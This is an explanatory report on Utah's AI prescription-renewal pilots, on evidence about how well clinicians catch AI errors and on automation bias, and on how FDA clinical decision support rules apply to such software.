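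The software could help with some of the other reasons patients miss doses. Lisinopril, for example, often causes a cough. A patient who has been skipping tablets because of it might say so when the software asks about side effects, and a physician could then switch the patient to another drug. But this only works if the patient starts a renewal. Someone who has stopped taking lisinopril has little reason to request more, and the software has no way to reach them.

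The people most likely to benefit are those who want their medicine but cannot see a doctor in time, especially those who live in rural areas or are between doctors. Renewing their prescriptions within minutes could prevent a gap of several weeks in treatment. Patients whose own clinic would have approved the request the same afternoon gain mostly convenience.

The state does not yet know how many users belong to each group. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. The new measures in the contract's third phase, patient satisfaction and time to renewal, would not answer this question. The state also plans to track adherence. The most useful test would compare patients with and without access to the service on how many days they have their medicine. A before-and-after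 comparison of users could mislead because people who seek out a renewal website may already be unusually determined to stay on their treatment.

### Utah's later pilots

Utah has since approved other companies to issue prescriptions, with different tasks and different amounts of review.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric medicines | Start or renew acne treatments applied to the skin |
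| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | Monthly | Monthly | Weekly |

Legion's software covers a narrower range of drugs than Doctronic's, mainly antidepressants such as SSRIs. It cannot renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules are stricter than a general instruction to escalate complex cases, but they depend on the software recognising the signs from what the patient tells it.

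Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September 2026, goes further by letting the AI issue a first prescription. Adults in Utah send facial images and answer questions, and the software selects a treatment for mild or moderate acne. It cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription in advance for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval, and physicians review them daily.

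A first prescription adds the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Doctronic and Legion can rely on an earlier clinician's diagnosis of high blood pressure or depression, but Nolla's software may be the first to assess the patient's skin. It could mistake rosacea, another common cause of facial redness and spots, for acne. Most such mistakes should do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, although some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy.

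Nolla restricts the software to treatment pathways approved in advance, so it cannot make up a drug or dose. This is closer to UpDoc's design than to Doctronic's, although Nolla's AI still chooses between the pathways. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. If clinicians disagreed with 4% of recommendations during the second phase, 20 of the 500 patients would receive a prescription that a physician would have changed. With daily review, a physician could contact most of those patients within a day or so, but some would already have started the treatment.

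Two more companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, had permission but had not started by early October. August AI plans to authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women, which involves no drugs. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three of the newest pilots could eventually operate without human review of each case. Utah has also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

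## How well clinicians catch the system's errors

Prior review, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, protects patients only if the physician notices the bad renewals. Physicians, like software, miss some errors, so human review is part of the system and has its own error rate, which researchers can measure.

### The combined error rate

Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still reach patients is then e × (1 − c). For example, if the software writes 10,000 orders, 3% of them are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the reviewer stops 180 of the 300 wrong orders and the other 120 reach patients, which is 1.2% of all orders.

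Reviewers also overturn outputs that were right. If f is the share of good outputs that they wrongly change or reject, the total error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

With f at 1%, the reviewer wrongly overrides 97 of the 9,700 good orders, and the total number of errors rises from 120 to 217, which is still below the 300 without review. Review adds more errors than it removes once f exceeds e × c ÷ (1 − e), which is about 1.9% here. The formula counts both kinds of error equally, though their effects on the patient may differ greatly. Rejecting a sound renewal of an allergy tablet delays treatment by a day or two, while approving the wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed.

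Now suppose a new version of the software cuts its error rate to 0.5%. A doctor who approves 60 orders a day used to get about nine wrong ones in a five-day week, and would now get about three every two weeks. If the doctor's attention falls as a result, the figures might look like this.

| Software's error rate | Errors caught | Good orders overturned | Wrong orders per 10,000, no review | Wrong orders per 10,000, with review |
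|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | None | 300 | 120 |
| 3% | 60% | 1% | 300 | 217 |
| 0.5% | 60% | None | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 30% | None | 50 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 1% | 50 | About 135 |

Patients are much safer with the better software, but the doctor reviewing its orders contributes little. In the fourth row, the doctor reads 10,000 orders to stop 15 errors. In the last row, the doctor causes more errors than the software does, although a less attentive doctor would probably also overturn fewer good orders.

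Good evidence shows that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

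The comparison is imperfect because one set of readings took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment that found the same effect. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, 16% when they appeared in one in 10 and 30% when they appeared in one in 100. Both studies involved searching images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a doctor reading prescriptions.

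The catch rate also differs from the doctor's general accuracy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A doctor working alone might get 10% of cases wrong. If the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the doctor would also be wrong in 10% of the 3% of cases the software gets wrong, or 0.3% of all cases. If both tend to fail on the same difficult cases, and the doctor would be wrong in half of the cases the software gets wrong, the figure is 1.5%. Both calculations assume that the software's answer does not sway the doctor.

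### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers who deliberately gave doctors wrong advice have found that it often sways them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians could see the original recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

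Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the altered advice was wrong in only three, so the drop in score on those three was probably larger. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

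The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have done better with no advice. Some of the gap between the groups reflects the good advice that the second group did not receive on three cases. An AI system that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic. Doctors might have become suspicious after the first obvious mistake, in which case a rare error could have a greater effect in ordinary practice.

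Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured by the average rating of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result suggests that doctors check more effectively when cues show them where to look. The traffic light would fail whenever the rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

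A model's own errors can be harder to spot than planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

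Physicians abandoned correct answers more often when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the cases with apparent support may have been more difficult in other ways. Still, links to evidence are a common way to make AI advice easier to check, and here they often accompanied a wrong change of mind. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar finding by Jabbour and colleagues that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

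The closest test of clinicians approving a queue of AI outputs involved replies to patient messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and put errors in four of the drafts, according to PCMedProject's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

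Five to seven physicians in 20 is a catch rate of 25 to 35%. At that rate, 195 to 225 of the 300 wrong orders in the earlier example would get through, compared with 120 at a 60% catch rate.

### Earlier studies in radiology

Researchers measured the same tendency before language models were common in clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, with a suggested category for each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

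| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product, so the study measured how people respond to advice they believe is from a machine.

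A more recent trial with a real system found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120. In 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in place of a correct diagnosis. They were specialists who could check the AI's answer directly against the tissue images. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because in some of those cases they may have been wrong with or without the AI.

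### Loss of skill after routine use

Doctors may also become worse at catching the software's errors over the years if they rarely do the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a 2025 study of four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

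The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the fall. It covered only about three months before the change and three months after it. Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it, too few to show whether cancer detection rose or fell.

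In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
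|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but did not clearly keep the improvement. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and the study could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

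Together the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern, but they do not establish it. Neither tested the kind of judgement a doctor uses to approve a prescription. A hospital that relies on reviewers for years would need to keep measuring how well they do without the software.

### Where people and software do better together

Several studies found that people and AI made fewer errors together than people did alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checked clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, and showed a red alert for serious problems. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in taking histories, ordering tests, diagnosing and treating.

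The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group. After Penda made the tool more reliable and supported its use more actively, the figure fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. With this tool, the clinician examines the patient and forms a view before the software comments, so the two judgements are more independent than when a doctor reads a finished order.

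*AI Consilium* also summarises randomised trials in which doctors with a language model outperformed doctors using conventional resources. In one, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial clearly showed that doctors with the AI outperformed the AI alone. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving doctors AI assistance than for having a doctor check the AI's decisions, as prior review does.

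*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. The trial did not test whether doctors would notice a wrong assessment.

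The largest trial concerns breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

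| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings, and it did not. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

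The AI in this trial made only one decision without human approval, which was whether to withhold the second radiologist. A person still judged every scan. The design directed more human attention to the scans most likely to show cancer. If Evans and colleagues are right, readers are also less likely to miss cancer in those scans. The trial cannot separate this effect from the effect of the marks on the images. It also involved only one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists in one country.

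### When AI takes the history and a physician approves the advice

In another approach, the AI talks with the patient but only a doctor gives advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which Google researchers tested with AMIE, an experimental language-model system for medical conversations.

1. AMIE interviews the patient by text. It may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.
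2. AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the note and the full conversation, and edits whatever needs changing.
4. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no individual advice until then.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did AMIE's part under the same rules. The reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

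AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers approved its message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study.

The reviewers' edits made AMIE's list of possible diagnoses more appropriate in four cases and less appropriate in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases. The formula predicts this pattern because a reviewer checking a more accurate source has fewer errors to catch and more good answers to spoil. Reviewers were better at correcting facts. AMIE's notes sometimes contained details that did not match the conversation, and the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected these.

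Some of the apparent harm may come from the study's design. The reviewers had no training for the task, and the independent physicians who graded the edits may have had a different clinic in mind than the reviewers did. Several reviewers said in interviews that they wanted to contact the patient directly. The human comparison groups were also doing an unfamiliar job, so the study is weak evidence that AMIE would outperform them in ordinary practice.

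Some companies already use related designs. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, where a chatbot takes the history and a clinician who deals with the patient must review any prescription. At the French company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over. This lets the doctor ask a missing question while the patient is still there, but a doctor must be available throughout.

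### Approving a queue of AI-written orders

Review adds safety only if the reviewer has time, independent information, competence and the power to refuse without penalty. The doctor from the earlier example, who has 60 AI-written dose changes to approve at the end of the day, could easily lack all four.

Reviewing 60 orders at three minutes each would take three hours. If the doctor has 20 minutes, each order gets 20 seconds, which is enough to notice a dose ten times too high but not to find out why a patient's glucose has risen. Employers may underestimate how long review takes because they expect AI to save time. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) reports that correcting AI-drafted messages can use up the time the drafts were meant to save.

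More time helps only if the doctor has something to check the order against. If the queue shows only the new dose and the AI's summary, a doctor can confirm that the dose follows from the summary, but cannot discover skipped injections that the summary omits. A doctor who was at the visit is much better placed to notice them. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to spot, according to the same review, because the reader has to think of what is missing. A doctor reviewing the dose queue would need at least the raw glucose readings, the injection log and a way to call the patient.

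To be competent to catch an error, a clinician must be skilled at the particular decision being checked. The doctor on duty may be a dermatologist who has not adjusted insulin since training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The hospital could send insulin orders to clinicians who manage diabetes regularly, but this is expensive and removes much of the reason for a shared queue.

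Clinicians have to be able to refuse a recommendation as easily as they can approve it. In many queues, refusing means writing a reason, choosing another dose and perhaps phoning the patient. An employer may also track how quickly doctors clear the queue. In Utah, each refusal counts against the agreement rate that Legion has to reach. The law may also discourage refusal, since doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

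### Telling real review from nominal review

A hospital can learn little from a high approval rate about whether doctors are reading the orders. If the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of orders and one who reads nothing approves 100%. The hospital can learn more by planting errors among the orders. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they inserted known cancers into a clinic's work, and they suggested their method for routine audits. The ordering system would have to stop the planted orders from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 74%. The hospital would also need other doctors to recheck a sample of rejected orders, to estimate how many good orders the reviewers reject.

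Prior review is a safeguard when reviewers catch a substantial share of the system's errors under their normal workload and rarely make good orders worse. The evidence suggests this is most likely when they can examine the original image or talk to the patient, form their own view before reading the software's, and focus on the cases with the highest risk of error. Where the software is more accurate than its reviewers, as AMIE may have been, a hospital could let them correct facts, request information and stop an order, but require a second opinion before they replace a diagnosis.

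If a doctor approves dozens of orders in a few minutes, relying on the AI's own summary, the review is nominal. When assessing safety, a hospital should treat such software as if it carried out orders without approval, and ask whether it would be willing to use it that way.

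## When medical-device law applies to software that recommends or acts

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice also affects whether the FDA regulates the software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, mainly software that advises a professional who can examine the reasons for the advice. Most other software meant to diagnose or treat disease is still a device. Its maker generally needs the FDA's permission before selling it and must report serious injuries and malfunctions afterwards.

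### The four conditions in the Cures Act

Decision support falls outside device law only if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets the Act, numbers them Criteria 1 to 4.

| Condition | What the Act requires | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signal (Criterion 1) | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor | Detecting an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing |
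| Information (Criterion 2) | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
| Recommendation (Criterion 3) | It supports a health care professional or gives one recommendations | Giving the advice to a patient |
| Review (Criterion 4) | It lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice, so that they do not rely primarily on the software | Sounding an alarm for a stroke, which leaves no time for review |

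Whether a measurement meets the signal condition can depend on how often it is taken. The FDA counts a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but counts readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern, which fails the condition. It acknowledges a continuum between the two. Daily blood chemistry results for a hospital patient meet the condition, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings are a pattern. The software that proposed 22 units of insulin for the patient with diabetes used two weeks of sensor data, so it would be a device even if it only gave the doctor a list of options.

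The conditions mostly don't depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer specialist can fall outside device law, while software that advises a patient about a mild illness is covered. But if software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the Act lets the health secretary bring it back under regulation by issuing an order after public comment.

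### Four versions of one product

Suppose software for treating high blood pressure reads the patient's diagnosis, age, kidney test results and clinic blood pressure readings from the medical record, and compares them with published guidelines. These inputs meet the signal and information conditions, so whether medical-device law applies depends on what the software does with its conclusion.

| Version | Recommendation condition | Review condition | Device? |
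|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks several drugs for the doctor | Meets | Meets, if the doctor can check the basis | No |
| Recommends only lisinopril to the doctor | Fails | Meets, if the doctor can check the basis | Yes, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| Tells the patient to change the dose | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Sends a prescription to the pharmacy without approval | Fails | Fails | Yes |

The ranked list meets the recommendation condition because the FDA accepts lists of options, including prioritised ones. For the list to meet the review condition, the company should identify the inputs, explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and describe the patients in the data. The output should also flag missing information. In one of the FDA's examples, a ranked list of depression treatments fails because the doctor cannot see the full studies behind it or tell which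 studies best match the patient.

The guidance allows AI methods, but the FDA wants the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. That is difficult with a language model, whose explanations can be unreliable. A safer design would link each option to a guideline passage the doctor can read.

The version that recommends only lisinopril fails because the FDA treats a specific treatment output as directing the doctor's judgement, even though the doctor can reject it. The version for patients fails because a patient is not a health care professional. For the same reason, it also fails the review condition as the Act is worded, however good its explanation is. The FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk patient software under other policies, but an app that changes the dose of a prescription drug would probably not qualify.

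None of the FDA's examples involves software that sends an order without a doctor's approval, but the text leaves little doubt that device law applies to it. Such software replaces the doctor's judgement, and no doctor reviews the basis for the order before it takes effect.

Medical-device law therefore applies before software carries out a treatment. Giving a single recommendation is already a device function, even though nothing happens to the patient until a doctor agrees. Whether software is a device also depends mainly on what its developer intends it to do. If a hospital gives its doctors 20 minutes to approve 60 orders, the rushed review does not by itself make the software a device. But a developer that advertised such speed would find it harder to argue that it intends doctors to rely on their own judgement.

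### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. It reissued the new version on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions. The guidance does not bind companies or the agency.

The best-known change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The 2026 guidance drops that wording. A specific output still fails the recommendation condition, but the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions.

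The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
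| Assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one form of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) refers to "major interpretive changes" to the recommendation condition, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute on single outputs and is only extending enforcement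 discretion to them. The guidance supports Covington's reading, since software with a single output still fails the condition. The practical effect may nonetheless be large, because a company whose product qualifies for enforcement discretion no longer needs to seek clearance.

The number of products that qualify depends on the meaning of "clinically appropriate", which the FDA does not define. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many readers wrongly think the policy permits any single output. The FDA comes closest to a definition in an example about diagnosis, where software may give one answer if the alternatives are "highly improbable". But its antibiotic example seems looser, since doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics.

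Guidelines accept several kinds of drug as a first treatment for many patients with high blood pressure. On a strict reading, software that recommends only lisinopril for these patients would therefore remain subject to enforcement. The company could satisfy the recommendation condition by listing two alternatives below lisinopril, but this would do little for patients if doctors simply accepted the first item on the list.

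The other main change is where the FDA considers urgency and automation bias. In 2022 it considered both under the recommendation condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their public webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the agency has removed urgency from that condition but still considers it under the review condition. The 2026 guidance discusses automation bias there too. The FDA reasons that people rely more on software when they have no time to consider other information, so a doctor cannot independently review urgent advice.

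Urgency now counts under the review condition instead of the recommendation condition, which moves the requirement more than it relaxes it. Software must still meet the review condition under the new policy, so urgent advice stays regulated. If urgency counted only under the recommendation condition, the FDA's discretion over that condition could have extended to urgent advice. The OVISS study's rule for when to start vasopressin in septic shock would probably fail three conditions, because it uses hourly measurements, it gives a specific instruction to start or wait, and the decision is urgent.

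The 2026 guidance gives developers of long-term risk scores more freedom than before. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review of work from 2024 and 2025, advised treating overdose risk scores as likely medical devices unless developers made them transparent, reviewable and non-directive. Now a score that helps a doctor plan care over months might qualify for enforcement discretion, but one that blocks a prescription would be much harder to defend because it directs the doctor's decision.

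### What device status requires

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from class I to class III. Many class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Most others reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
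| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to that one | UpDoc's insulin adviser |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in type and of low to moderate risk | General rules and specific controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective | IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective | Automated external defibrillators |

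A De Novo decision also sets the requirements for later products of the same type. The FDA used this route for Control-IQ in 2019 and created a category for insulin controllers. That category carries the logging, training and communication requirements described earlier. Later controllers could then seek 510(k) clearance by comparison with an existing one.

Clearance by comparison with an existing device is faster, but it can require much less new evidence, as it did for UpDoc. The maker of a language-model system that renews prescriptions for many drugs, like Doctronic's, would have trouble finding a similar device. The system would probably need a De Novo decision, or premarket approval if the FDA considered it high-risk.

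The FDA reviews a particular version of a device, but companies update AI software often. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks each change might introduce. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in 2024.

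For a language-model product, the plan would have to cover changes to the underlying model. For example, the company could commit to rerunning 2,000 test conversations if an outside supplier replaces the model that asks patients about side effects. It could also commit to releasing the update only if the new model misses no more of the serious symptoms than the old one did. A plan that only allowed "model improvements" would give the FDA little to assess. Adding a new group of drugs would change what the product is for and would usually need a new review.

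After the device goes on sale, the company must maintain a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes recalls. This is how the faults in Tandem's insulin pumps became public. Doctronic instead sends monthly reports to Utah, which can change or cancel the pilot but has no authority over the product in other states.

### Whether Utah's system is an unapproved device

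Law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and oncologist Ravi Parikh made the main case against the pilot's legality in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. They argue that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device" under federal law, according to extracts in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. If they are right, the company would normally have needed the FDA's authorisation before offering the system to patients. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this requirement applies even to a pilot.

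The FDA's guidance strongly supports their view. Once the pilot reaches its second phase, the software will send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's prior approval, like the fourth version of the blood pressure product. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) also concludes that this use meets the definition of a device in the agency's guidance documents.

Medical-device law probably applies even now, in the first phase, though this is less clear. While a physician approves every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its software only makes a recommendation to a professional. In its favor, renewal may sometimes be the only clinically appropriate option, and the decision is rarely urgent. But the FDA considers what a company intends its product to do, and Doctronic's contract with Utah provides for renewals without prior approval. The software also deals directly with patients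 throughout.

Nolla's acne pilot is an easier case. The software chooses a treatment by analysing photographs of the patient's face, and the FDA counts photographs analysed for a medical purpose as medical images. The software would therefore fail the signal condition even if a physician reviewed every prescription.

A state can suspend only its own rules, so Utah's agreement does not settle how federal law applies. Gerke and colleagues argue that federal law would override any state permission that conflicts with it. They also question whether software can issue a valid prescription under federal law, which is a separate issue from whether the software is a device.

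Utah and Doctronic see the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilot, summed up the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, has said AI renewals may count as the practice of medicine, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

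This position has some merit, because renewing prescriptions is part of a doctor's work and federal device law does not govern how doctors treat patients. Bressman, who opposes the way Utah has run the pilot, agrees that generative AI resembles a human practitioner more than a traditional device, because one model can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients.

But a task that is part of medicine when a doctor does it can still be a device function when software does it. The FDA regulates IDx-DR, for example, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Congress also set specific conditions for excluding decision-support software from device law, which it would hardly have needed if doing a doctor's work were enough to exclude software. Gerke and colleagues have the better argument under the current statutory text, though no court has ruled on it.

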